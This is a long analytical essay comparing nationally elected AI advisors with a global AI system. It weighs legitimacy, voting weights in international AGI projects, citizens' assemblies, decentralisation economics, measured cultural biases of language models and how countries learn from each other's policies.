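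Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that there is no single public will for an AI system to find. If they are right, even a capable system could not replace elections by working out what people want. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, b beats a by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, so an AI that reports "what the people want" has already chosen between them. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people reflect and find common ground, but not as a basis for binding decisions. They also warn that a representative who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can treat opponents as enemies of that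 will. On this view, consent has to be something people give and can withdraw.

A company can also publish its system's values without the consent of the people who use it. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the document's openness but objects that the people Claude serves in dozens of countries never authorised it. He calls the absence of any democratic body with the authority to set such principles a "political community deficit". In 2023, about a thousand Americans had helped Anthropic write principles for a test model, and their list overlapped with the company's own by roughly half.

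National elections would not remove this deficit if the winning advisor were adapted from a foreign base model. Mexicans could vote to put drinking water ahead of export crops, but the underlying model might still apply a standard of fairness set by a team in San Francisco. Anthropic's experiment involved a thousand people, but they were all American.

### Countries without free elections

The third premise is false of many countries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74 per cent of the world's people, about six billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. Electoral autocracies, whose elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic, accounted for 46 per cent of the world's population, and closed autocracies for 28 per cent. Only 7 per cent lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also keep the government in check.

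The exact totals are uncertain because 21 countries lie close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Mexico is one of them, and Nord and colleagues place it just on the autocratic side. An election for a Mexican AI advisor would therefore take place in a country where experts already doubt that ordinary elections work well enough.

For most of the world's people, then, a national system would fail the test that its defenders apply to a global one. Emiratis, for example, can remove neither their cabinet nor its AI advisor. But an Emirati who did not choose the Cabinet AI Advisor would not have chosen a global system either. She would have a real choice about the global system only if the Emirates held an election that her government could not control, and it is hard to see who would run one.

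In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal countries should treat some undemocratic ones as equals, provided that they respect human rights, do not attack others and consult the groups that make up their society. On this view, other countries would have to respect a national AI advisor that such a government chose, even if its people had never voted for it. However, Rawls's standard concerns what outsiders may do, and a government can meet it without its people having authorised the system.

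### Self-determination or cosmopolitan democracy

Rawls, Miller and Thomas Nagel all doubt that the world could govern itself as a democratic country does. Rawls agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Miller argues that democracy depends on trust, because people must accept losing a vote and sometimes make sacrifices for strangers. He thinks a shared national identity supplies much of this trust. Nagel argues that the full demands of justice arise between people who live under a common government that can force them to obey and that acts in their name, and no such government exists for the world.

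David Held and Daniele Archibugi developed the idea of cosmopolitan democracy in response to decisions that national voters cannot control. They proposed adding democratic institutions above the state without abolishing states, and Archibugi supports a world parliament. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), Held proposed assigning an issue to a level of government by asking how many people it affects, how strongly, and whether a lower level could deal with it effectively. Under this test, a body shared by the United States and Mexico would probably manage the Rio Grande, and a global body would probably handle the early response to a pandemic. A global AI system could then have authority over pandemics but not over school curricula.

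The two sides disagree about whether a common identity has to come before common institutions. If Miller is right, a world parliament would fail because its voters would not yet see each other as fellow citizens. Held's supporters can reply that many countries built common institutions before their people had much of a common identity, and that the institutions helped to create one. History has examples of both orders, so this dispute will not settle whether a world electorate could work.

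In the European Union, national parliaments can contest decisions made above the state, though only weakly. They have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law covers something their countries should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the draft. As Rost describes, this first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the regulation, but the reason it gave was lack of support among governments, and the rules would have allowed it to proceed. A regional AI system could therefore start with some existing means of contesting its decisions, while a global one would mostly have to create them.

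### What a vote in a global system would be worth

Suppose all countries agreed to elect a global system, with one vote for each of the world's 8 billion people. A country of 10 million would have

10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125%

of the votes. Even if all its people voted the same way, they could change the result only if the rest of the world was almost evenly split. In an election for a national system, they would have all the votes.

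A country of 10 million people would have 0.125 per cent of the votes in a global electorate of 8 billion. A town of 12,500 people has the same share of the votes in that country, and few people would say that the town lives under foreign rule. The two cases differ only if the country's people do not regard the rest of the global electorate as their own, which is Miller's concern. They may also not vote as a bloc, since farmers in different countries might agree with each other about water more than with city dwellers at home.

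If each of the 179 countries that Nord and colleagues classify had one vote, the same country would have 1/179 of the votes, or 0.56 per cent. This rule protects small countries at the expense of people in large ones. A majority of countries could represent less than 5 per cent of the world's population.

Governments might also cast the votes themselves, as they do in most international bodies. Autocratic governments would then have 74 per cent of the votes if votes were proportional to population, and 51 per cent (92 of 179) if each country had one vote. Neither rule would produce the kind of authorisation that the legitimacy argument requires.

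Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rejects both rules in *AGI and World Government* (2026) and recommends fixed, weighted votes instead. The note considers several governments jointly building AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work) through a project that might become a world government. Forethought holds its recommendations only weakly, and they apply better to a global AI ruler than to an advisor.

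Forethought would keep the votes fixed because populations might grow very fast after AGI, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. A fast-growing faction within a democracy could do the same. Forethought would weight the votes because one vote per country gives people in small countries far too much power. It claims that around 100 countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. That count seems too high, since a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to qualify, and only about 60 members of the United Nations are that small. But the imbalance is real. Forethought adds that the United States would be more likely to accept weighted votes.

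Forethought admits that fixed weights reduce the voting power of each citizen in a growing country. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years, and each citizen's voting power halves. The note therefore recommends an interim arrangement with a date for renegotiation.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) a combined 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent of the equity would go to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes.

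| Rule | Country of 10 million | United States | Autocratic governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.125% | 4.3% | 74% |
| One country, one vote | 0.56% | 0.56% | 51% |
| Forethought's fixed weights | About 0.03% of the equity | 52% | At most 33% |

A country of 10 million outside the founding group would not get a seat on the board unless it bought more equity, because a seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to make these decisions on their own. Forethought concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the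 only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. Nagel similarly thought that global institutions in general would probably begin as unjust arrangements that suited powerful states, and that demands for justice would follow.

The majority required matters as well as the voting weights. As Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* explains, a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted. The rules for a global AI system could, for example, require three-quarters of the votes to expand its mandate but only one-third to suspend the system. Small countries would then have a better chance of stopping a system that had gone wrong, although a hostile minority could also switch it off during a crisis.

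Forethought would also limit the founding coalition to democracies, partly because of a survey of 24 countries. In it, 64 per cent of people approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the same note on the forum LessWrong, lists eight such countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

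The data appear to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), where median support across all 24 countries is only 31 per cent, ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. Forethought does not explain its calculation, but it may have weighted the countries by population, which would give India a very large influence on the result.

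Neither figure is strong evidence of how people would vote in a global system. Pew asked about people's own countries and did not survey China. It also asked what would make their democracy work better, and hardly anybody proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. Even in Greece, Israel and Spain, where the idea was most common, only 1 per cent did so. There is also an objection in principle, because if a decision needs the authorisation of the people it binds, the organisers cannot exclude some of them on the grounds that they might vote the wrong way.

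### Global citizens' assemblies

Supporters of global citizens' assemblies think the world could begin to authorise AI without a world parliament. Organisers select an assembly's members partly by lottery so that they resemble the wider population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Patel and Wilson (2025) argue in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that power over AI already lies at the global level, where citizens have almost no voice. They describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that launched in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and planned to take up AI in early 2026.

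The practical obstacles seem manageable. According to Democracy Without Borders, the project "We, the Internet" brought more than 5,500 people from 77 countries into discussions about the future of the internet. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how a 105-member global assembly chose its participants for 2026. An algorithm picked points on a world map, favouring populous regions and giving slightly more weight to those threatened by climate change. Local organisations then found candidates near each point. Members were scheduled to attend 14 three-hour online sessions, so each would spend up to 42 hours on the subject, far more than most voters spend on an election.

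The numbers are less encouraging for representation, because each of the 105 members stands for about 76 million of the world's 8 billion people. If organisers drew the seats purely by population, a country of 10 million would have about a one-in-eight chance of getting one. A random sample this small also has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 50 would not show which side most people in the world were on. A larger assembly, or many local ones that discussed the same questions, would help with both problems.

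People outside the assembly cannot vote its members out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if an assembly makes binding decisions, everyone else has to defer to strangers they did not choose. This objection is weaker if the assembly only advises, but an advisory assembly cannot replace a bad AI system.

Current proposals are mostly for advisory roles. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organisers of international talks to create "docking points" where they would consider the results of public deliberation. Connected by Data (2026), one of the groups involved, reports that a roundtable in Geneva launched the Citizens' Track on 7 July. Its organisers want it to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

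Governments could give an assembly more power without letting it rule. If a global system had a five-year sunset clause, they could agree to convene a new assembly before each renewal, give it access to the system's full record, and hold national referendums if the assembly recommended shutting the system down. People in countries with free elections would then have a real chance to withdraw their consent. An assembly member from an autocracy might have to criticise a system her government wanted to keep, so the organisers would need to protect her identity.

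## Local differences in values and effects across borders

Even if everyone in the world authorised a global system, it might serve many of them worse than a national one, because people in different countries want different things. According to the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972, letting each place set its own policy does at least as well as giving all of them the same one, provided that the policy has no spillovers (effects on people elsewhere) and that central provision saves no money. Oates was writing about towns, states and central governments, but his reasoning also applies to countries and a global AI system.

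### What a single policy costs

Suppose two countries must decide how strictly to limit the sale of alcohol, on a scale from 0 to 10. People in one country want level 2, people in the other want level 6, and each country loses the square of the distance between the level it wants and the level it gets. A global system that had to recommend one level for both would do least harm with 4:

(4 − 2)² + (4 − 6)² = 8

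Two national advisors would recommend 2 and 6, and neither country would lose anything. Because the losses are squared, the loss from a single level rises steeply as the countries' preferences move apart. If the countries wanted 2 and 10, the best single level would be 6, with a total loss of 32. If both wanted 4, a single level would cause no loss, and separate systems would have no advantage.

Oates's condition about cost may not hold for AI. If running a second system cost the equivalent of more than 8, the two countries would do better to share one and accept level 4. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, and that most should adapt the best one available. OpenAI sells such a model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But adapting a model costs much less than building one, and the saving matters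 most to small countries.

### Shared goods and free-riding

The result changes if the countries also need something that benefits them both, such as a network that detects new diseases. Suppose each can supply up to 10 units of it. A unit costs its supplier 1 and gives each country a benefit of b, where b lies between 0.5 and 1. An advisor that serves only its own voters would compare a benefit of b with a cost of 1 and recommend supplying nothing, and so would the advisor next door. But each unit is worth 2b to the two countries together, which is more than it costs. If both supplied all 10 units, their combined gain would be

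20 × (2b − 1) = 40b − 20

A global system would recommend full supply. If it also had to set alcohol policy at level 4 for both countries, it would be better than separate advisors only if 40b − 20 exceeds 8, so b must be above 0.7. When b is 0.6, the shared good is worth 4, and the countries are better off with separate advisors. When b is 0.8, it is worth 12, so sharing a system leaves them 4 better off.

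Free-riding, which means benefiting from what others supply without contributing, gets worse as the number of countries grows. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and costs $50 to avoid. A country that suffers 2 per cent of the damage gains $4 by avoiding it, so its national advisor would recommend against the cut. A country that suffers 20 per cent gains $40 and would make only the cuts that cost less than $40. A global system would recommend every cut that costs less than $200.

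National advisors could give some weight to people abroad if voters chose a mandate that allowed it. In the two-country example with b at 0.8, an advisor would recommend full supply if it valued a foreigner's gain at more than a quarter of a citizen's. Many voters might accept that weight, but with 190 countries and a small benefit to each, it would have to be much larger.

Pandemic policy involves both local values and effects across borders. How long to close schools depends partly on how people weigh children's education against the risk to their grandparents, and countries can reasonably differ. Reporting a new virus or variant quickly benefits people everywhere, but it can hurt the country that reports it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A national AI advisor with that example in its data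 might recommend waiting for more evidence, while a global one would recommend reporting at once, and perhaps compensating the reporting country.

Larger spillovers can strengthen or weaken the case for a central system. They strengthen it in the example because separate countries supply nothing. But *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that an increase in spillovers can favour separate choice if countries spend more on a shared good separately than a central government would. Each country then benefits more from its neighbours' existing spending as spillovers grow.

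### One system with different settings

A global system would not have to recommend level 4 to everyone. Oates assumed that central governments set uniform policies, and in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999) he argued that local governments are closer to the people and know things about their preferences and costs that a central agency is unlikely to know. An AI system that could consult millions of people in their own languages might know much more than those central agencies.

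The economists Besley and Coate, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, dropped the assumption of uniformity. They found that centralisation loses the disadvantages earlier economists had attributed to it if the central government is benevolent and can treat districts differently. Any case for decentralisation must then rest on politics. In the example, a global system would recommend levels 2 and 6 for alcohol and full supply of the shared good, and the countries would gain the whole 40b − 20. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against a flexible global system, unless there is reason to doubt that the system would use its flexibility fairly.

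AI researchers call the technical side of this pluralistic alignment, which means designing a system to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three versions:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It might set out the case for strict, moderate and light limits on alcohol.
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as one country's priorities.
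- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

The steerable model comes closest to a global system with settings for each country. The distributional model suits simulated opinion polls better than policy advice, because if 60 per cent of a country wanted strict limits and 40 per cent wanted light ones, it would recommend light limits 40 per cent of the time. An Overton-pluralistic model would work well as an advisor but could not govern, because governing requires choosing one policy.

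A model said to represent "the world" can also be seriously wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts correctly that half of all people prefer A, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. If the groups were countries, a global system with this error would predict their combined opinion correctly but could give both governments bad advice.

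Even if a model follows its settings faithfully, the question of who controls them remains. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns of a "values chokepoint" when the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values before anyone else can adapt it. OpenAI already offers governments localised versions of its model and is piloting one for students in Estonia. It allows localisation to affect language and tone, but not to change the substance or balance of the facts that ChatGPT presents. It also forbids any deployment to enable persecution or mass surveillance. These limits could protect people from their own governments, but a company wrote them. If the company allowed alcohol settings only from 3 upwards, the country that wanted level 2 would have to accept 3 or find another system.

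Within those limits, the government, rather than the people, may control the settings. OpenAI is reportedly working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which relays a report by Semafor, a person involved said that one aim was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's." It probably could not do that without changing the balance of facts it presents. OpenAI's rules let it leave out content for legal reasons if it tells the user that something is missing and why.

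A country that shares a global system gives up some control even if the country's own settings work perfectly. It may also be unable to check whether the system follows those settings. An elected national advisor would give voters more control, as long as it did not depend on a foreign base model. Separate national settings also cannot determine how countries should divide the water of a river they share.

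### Whose values current models express

Early studies suggested that AI models did not reflect local values everywhere people used them, which would make the settings matter more. Researchers published GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, in 2023 and used it to compare a model's answers with those of people in many countries. A 2024 study of five GPT models placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of cultural values.

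Newer models show a similar tendency. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas, for ten countries and in seven languages, and scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey. On average, the models' responses were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan, the models were 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, because they reproduced a traditional stereotype that no longer matches what Japanese people say. The individualist bias was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but reversed in those about authority at work.

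Telling the models which country a person came from had a large effect on their answers. Switching to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no real difference to GPT-5.4's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had found that the language of the question could steer models significantly towards a country's opinions, so the effect probably depends on the model. Egyptian officials could not assume that a global system would reflect their country's priorities just because they wrote to it in Arabic.

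Some of the bias concerns facts rather than values. *Location Not Found* (2026) examined 32 models and found that they gave American answers 50 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of the answers in the data were American. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, built by a research institute in Abu Dhabi, to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. An advisor with this bias could apply the wrong country's rules even when nobody has asked it about values.

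The exact scores deserve less trust than the general pattern. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models, with 30 different wordings of the instructions, and repeated one wording ten times. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again, σ_prompt is how much they vary with the wording, and σ_culture is how much the models differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), which means that the noise exceeded the differences researchers were trying to measure. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. Still, all ten models that answered enough questions were in the half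 of the map where people put more emphasis on self-expression, which fits the earlier evidence of a Western bias.

### Whether national models fit better

Many governments hope that sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power that a country owns or controls, will reflect their people's values. The chipmaker Nvidia encourages this hope, claiming that sovereign AI can codify a society's culture, common sense and history (quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, treats cultural fit as one consideration in deciding whether to build a model.

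China is a good test because its government requires domestic models to embody socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first covers moral foundations such as care, loyalty and authority. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and in Chinese, as a Chinese person, as an American, and with no stated nationality. The researchers compared the results with answers from about 1,000 people for the first survey and more than 5,000 for the second.

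All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the effect of a model's country of origin was about a tenth as large as this shared tilt towards American answers. On the other survey, origin made no detectable difference when the models were not assigned a nationality. Using Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity reduced the tilt only slightly. Like the American participants, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than Chinese participants did.

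Haslett and colleagues suggest that English-language training data and similar training methods may explain this, but they could not test it because companies keep their data secret. In their moral foundations results, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so that survey may not separate the two nations well. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) instead found a significant cultural divergence between GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE Bot. But they compared only two models, so the difference might have come from something other than nationality.

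*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. On the standard English questions, the average American was closer to the average Indian on a cultural map than any of the Indian models was. The study also scored each model on 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). No model leaned significantly towards India on the standard questions. Sarvam-M, an Indian model adapted from a French one, scored −0.22, closer to the American end than the French model did.

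Local adaptation did not reliably add knowledge either. Agarwal and colleagues could compare four of the Indian models with their base models on questions about Indian customs, and three did worse after adaptation. The largest drop was from 57 to 45 per cent correct, and the one improvement was from 50 to 53. When 115 Indians wrote short texts, suggestions from Sarvam-M made their writing more Westernised or exoticised, much as GPT-4o's did.

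One of the opinion questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 per cent of people thought it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17 per cent in the United States. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent. By the study's measure, this answer fails to reflect Indian opinion, but a closer fit is not always better, because an elected advisor that reflected this opinion might recommend abolishing the elections that keep it accountable.

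These results come mostly from adapted models, and a national model trained from scratch might do better. Jais 2, an Arabic model, was trained from scratch, according to *Jais 3* (2026), and its developers report in *Jais 2* (2026) that it does well on poetry, religion, cuisine and dream interpretation. Adaptation can also succeed. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models for Southeast Asia adapted from Nemotron, and the larger one improved in cultural knowledge and in all seven regional languages tested. But a model can know a country's poetry without sharing its priorities, and *PalmX 2025* (2025) notes that evaluations of Arabic models have focused mainly on standard language tasks and general knowledge.

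A shared language can also hide differences in values. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) argues that developers who aim for a single "Arabic culture" marginalise the differences between Arab regions. Values differ within countries too. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one standard measure, the average difference between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures.

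Disagreement within countries weakens the argument from local values for national systems. Suppose half of one country wants level 0 and half wants level 4, while another country is evenly split between 4 and 8. If loss is the square of the distance from what each person wants, national policies of 2 and 6 would leave everyone two levels away, for an average loss of 4. A uniform level of 4 would raise the average loss to 8. National policies would therefore remove only half the loss, and the people in both countries who want level 4 would prefer the uniform policy.

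Yao and colleagues also found that models could not replace real people as a source of this information. Models that played members of a culture, including regional and fine-tuned models, matched its values less well than random samples of its people did. The models matched what participants thought their community expected better than what participants wanted themselves, and they matched adults under 45 better than older adults. Even people's own survey answers are a poor guide to their specific decisions. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Chinese and Indian results might therefore differ if researchers tested advice on actual policies.

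For now, building a model at home does not seem to be enough to make it share the population's values. Countries would probably gain more by asking a broad range of their people about the decisions at hand. Either a national or a global system could use the answers, so the stronger reason to want a national system is control over how it uses them.

### Treaties between national advisors

National advisors could also overcome free-riding by negotiating. In the earlier example, they could agree that each country will supply 10 units of the shared good and keep its own alcohol policy. The table shows the two countries' combined gain under each arrangement, assuming that both governments follow the advice:

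| Arrangement | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| National advisors, no treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Global system, one policy for both | −4 | 4 |
| Global system, settings by country | 4 | 12 |
| National advisors, with a treaty | 4 minus bargaining costs | 12 minus bargaining costs |

A treaty is better than a uniform global system if bargaining costs less than 8. But each country would be tempted to break it. With b at 0.8, a country gains 6 a year if both comply. If it secretly supplies nothing while the other complies, it gains 8 and the other loses 2.

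Future gains can lead both countries to comply, provided they catch cheating quickly. Suppose each would stop supplying for good if it caught the other cheating, and each government values next year's gains at 75 per cent of this year's. Complying forever is then worth 6 / (1 − 0.75) = 24. Cheating is worth only 8 if the other side finds out after one year, but about 24.4 if it takes five years, slightly more than complying. AI could help by detecting violations sooner, for example from satellite images of power plants.

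A global advisor would not remove this temptation. It would recommend that both countries supply the shared good, but each government would still gain by ignoring the advice while the other followed it. Only a global ruler could compel them, and no existing institution could authorise one. Whether the advisors are national or global, countries would still need a treaty that penalises cheating.

Such treaties exist, but they are hard to design for large groups. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets countries set their own targets and has no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left it twice. Its members also cannot exclude a free-riding country from the benefits of a cooler climate.

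Bargaining also gets harder as more countries take part. If every pair of 195 countries made a separate deal, there would be 18,915 deals. A single treaty avoids this, but any country whose participation matters can hold out for better terms. AI advisors could draft and compare proposals much faster than diplomats, but they could not stop governments from exaggerating how much a deal would hurt them. Failed talks can also end in conflict. The members of the World Health Organization spent more than three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025, and they left the rules for sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines to further talks. Better forecasts alone would not have settled their disagreement about who should get what.

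## Whether countries would learn from each other's systems

Countries that cannot agree on a treaty may still learn from each other. If Mexico's AI advisor handles droughts well and Peru's handles them badly, Peru can switch to something like the Mexican system. A single global system would leave nobody to copy. This argument for national systems is a chain of five steps:

1. Countries try systems that differ in ways that matter.
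2. Those differences lead to different results.
3. People can see the results and tell that the system caused them.
4. Voters or governments respond by adopting the better systems.
5. The systems they adopt are better at giving people what they value.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five would hold is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The first step is doubtful, since Chinese and American models give similar answers and many countries would adapt the same few base models. The second fails if governments ignore the advice, because their policies would then be much the same even if their advisors were very different.

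Economists have studied three ways the later steps could work. People can move to better-run places, voters can compare their government with others, and governments can copy policies that succeed. Nearly all of this research concerns towns and states, so it applies only partly to countries with AI advisors.

### Moving to a better-run place

People have a reason to understate how much they want a public service if the government will tax them based on what they say. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a town that spends heavily on them, and someone who would rather have a municipal golf course moves elsewhere. With enough towns, almost everyone could find a close match.

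Tiebout's model depends on strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Everyone is assumed to live on dividends, so that their income doesn't depend on where they live. One town's services must not affect people in another, and each town must have an ideal population and try to reach it. Tiebout noted that his argument applied "with less force" to state governments. It applies even less to countries, because visas, languages and jobs make it harder to move between them. Fewer than one person in 25 lives outside the country where they were born.

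*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes mixed evidence, even within countries, on whether people sort themselves among communities as Tiebout's model predicts. Rhode and Strumpf reasoned that such sorting should make communities less alike over time, but found that they had grown more alike. In support of sorting, Eberts and Gronberg found that incomes varied less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts, and Banzhaf and Walsh found that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) conclude that Tiebout's model is far from compelling, either as a description of federal systems or as a guide to designing them.

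People may also know too little about their options. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) notes that American areas with many separate municipalities seem to supply public goods more efficiently than areas with one large government, even though studies of individual citizens find widespread ignorance. The few who move might be well informed, in which case towns would still have to compete for them.

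Hardly anyone would emigrate to get a better AI advisor, so the mechanism Tiebout described, in which people move to places whose policies they prefer, would have little effect here. But software crosses borders more easily than people do. A Peruvian farmer could read the Mexican advisor's published forecasts without leaving home, and Peru's government could license the whole system. Better systems would therefore spread mainly through the choices of voters and governments.

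### Comparing governments at the ballot box

Voters who stay where they are can compare their government's results with those of similar places. Economists call this yardstick competition. *Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1992) models it with taxes. In the model, a good official charges what a public service costs, and a bad one charges more to cover waste or private benefit. Voters see the tax but not the cost, so when taxes rise they cannot tell whether costs rose or the official is bad. If taxes stayed flat in a neighbouring state that faces the same costs, voters can conclude that their own official is bad.

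Suppose a fraction p of officials are good, and F is the chance that costs are low enough for a bad official's overcharging to escape notice. In a simple version of the model, where both states face identical costs and officials do not adjust their taxes to win votes, the chance that voters re-elect a bad official is

without a comparison: (1 − p) × F

with a comparison: (1 − p)² × F

If 60 per cent of officials are good and F is 0.5, comparison cuts the chance from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, both officials are bad and overcharge by the same amount. AI advisors could easily produce that situation. If Mexico and Peru adapted the same base model and it wasted money in both countries, voters in each would compare their country with the other and see nothing wrong.

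Besley and Case tested the idea on governors in 48 American states. One dataset covered income tax liabilities and 85 elections, and the other covered income and sales taxes and 266 elections between 1962 and 1989. When they estimated voting and tax setting jointly, each extra dollar of tax in neighbouring states was associated with 7 to 15 cents more in a governor's own state. A tax rise made a governor more likely to lose office, but a similar rise in neighbouring states cancelled nearly all of this effect.

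The pattern fits the theory, but the voting results are weak. In the joint estimates, they are 1.5 to 1.9 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about two. Besley and Case also counted most governors who chose not to run again as defeated, assuming that they expected to lose. And states may match each other's taxes for other reasons, such as keeping businesses from leaving.

Later tests have produced mixed results. *Tax policy and yardstick voting* (Vermeir et al., 2006) reports that Revelli found no sign of yardstick voting in British local elections from 1979 to 1990, whereas Bosch and Solé-Ollé studied more than 3,000 municipalities and found that incumbents lost votes when property taxes rose.

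Voters would find it harder to compare countries' AI advisors than their taxes. People can see how much tax they pay, but the only result of good advice may be that a crisis doesn't happen. Voters would also need to compare their country with one that has similar problems. For Mexico's voters, the neighbour they hear most about is the United States, which is much richer. Forecasts would be the easiest thing to compare. If every advisor had to publish its predictions in the same format, newspapers could rank the advisors by accuracy, although a government that controlled the newspapers could stop them from printing the ranking.

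### Copying what works

Governments can also learn directly from each other. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without putting the rest of the country at risk. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that this idea has since become widely accepted. Wallace Oates counted experimentation among the main benefits of decentralisation, and his 1999 survey describes "laboratory federalism" as a research topic of its own.

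In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied how 602 policies spread between American states over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states or states with similar voter preferences already had it. This is consistent with states learning from similar states, though states with similar preferences might also choose the same policy independently. Since 2000, the strongest predictor of adoption has been whether the same party controls the state and the earlier adopters. Policies now spread faster, but states seem to pay more attention to which party adopted a policy than to how well it worked.

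Similarly, a government might adopt an ally's AI advisor even if a rival's gave better advice, particularly if it feared that the rival had built in a way to spy on it. However, Callander and Harstad (2013) report in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that Buera and colleagues attributed most of the worldwide shift towards market policies in the late twentieth century to countries learning from similar ones.

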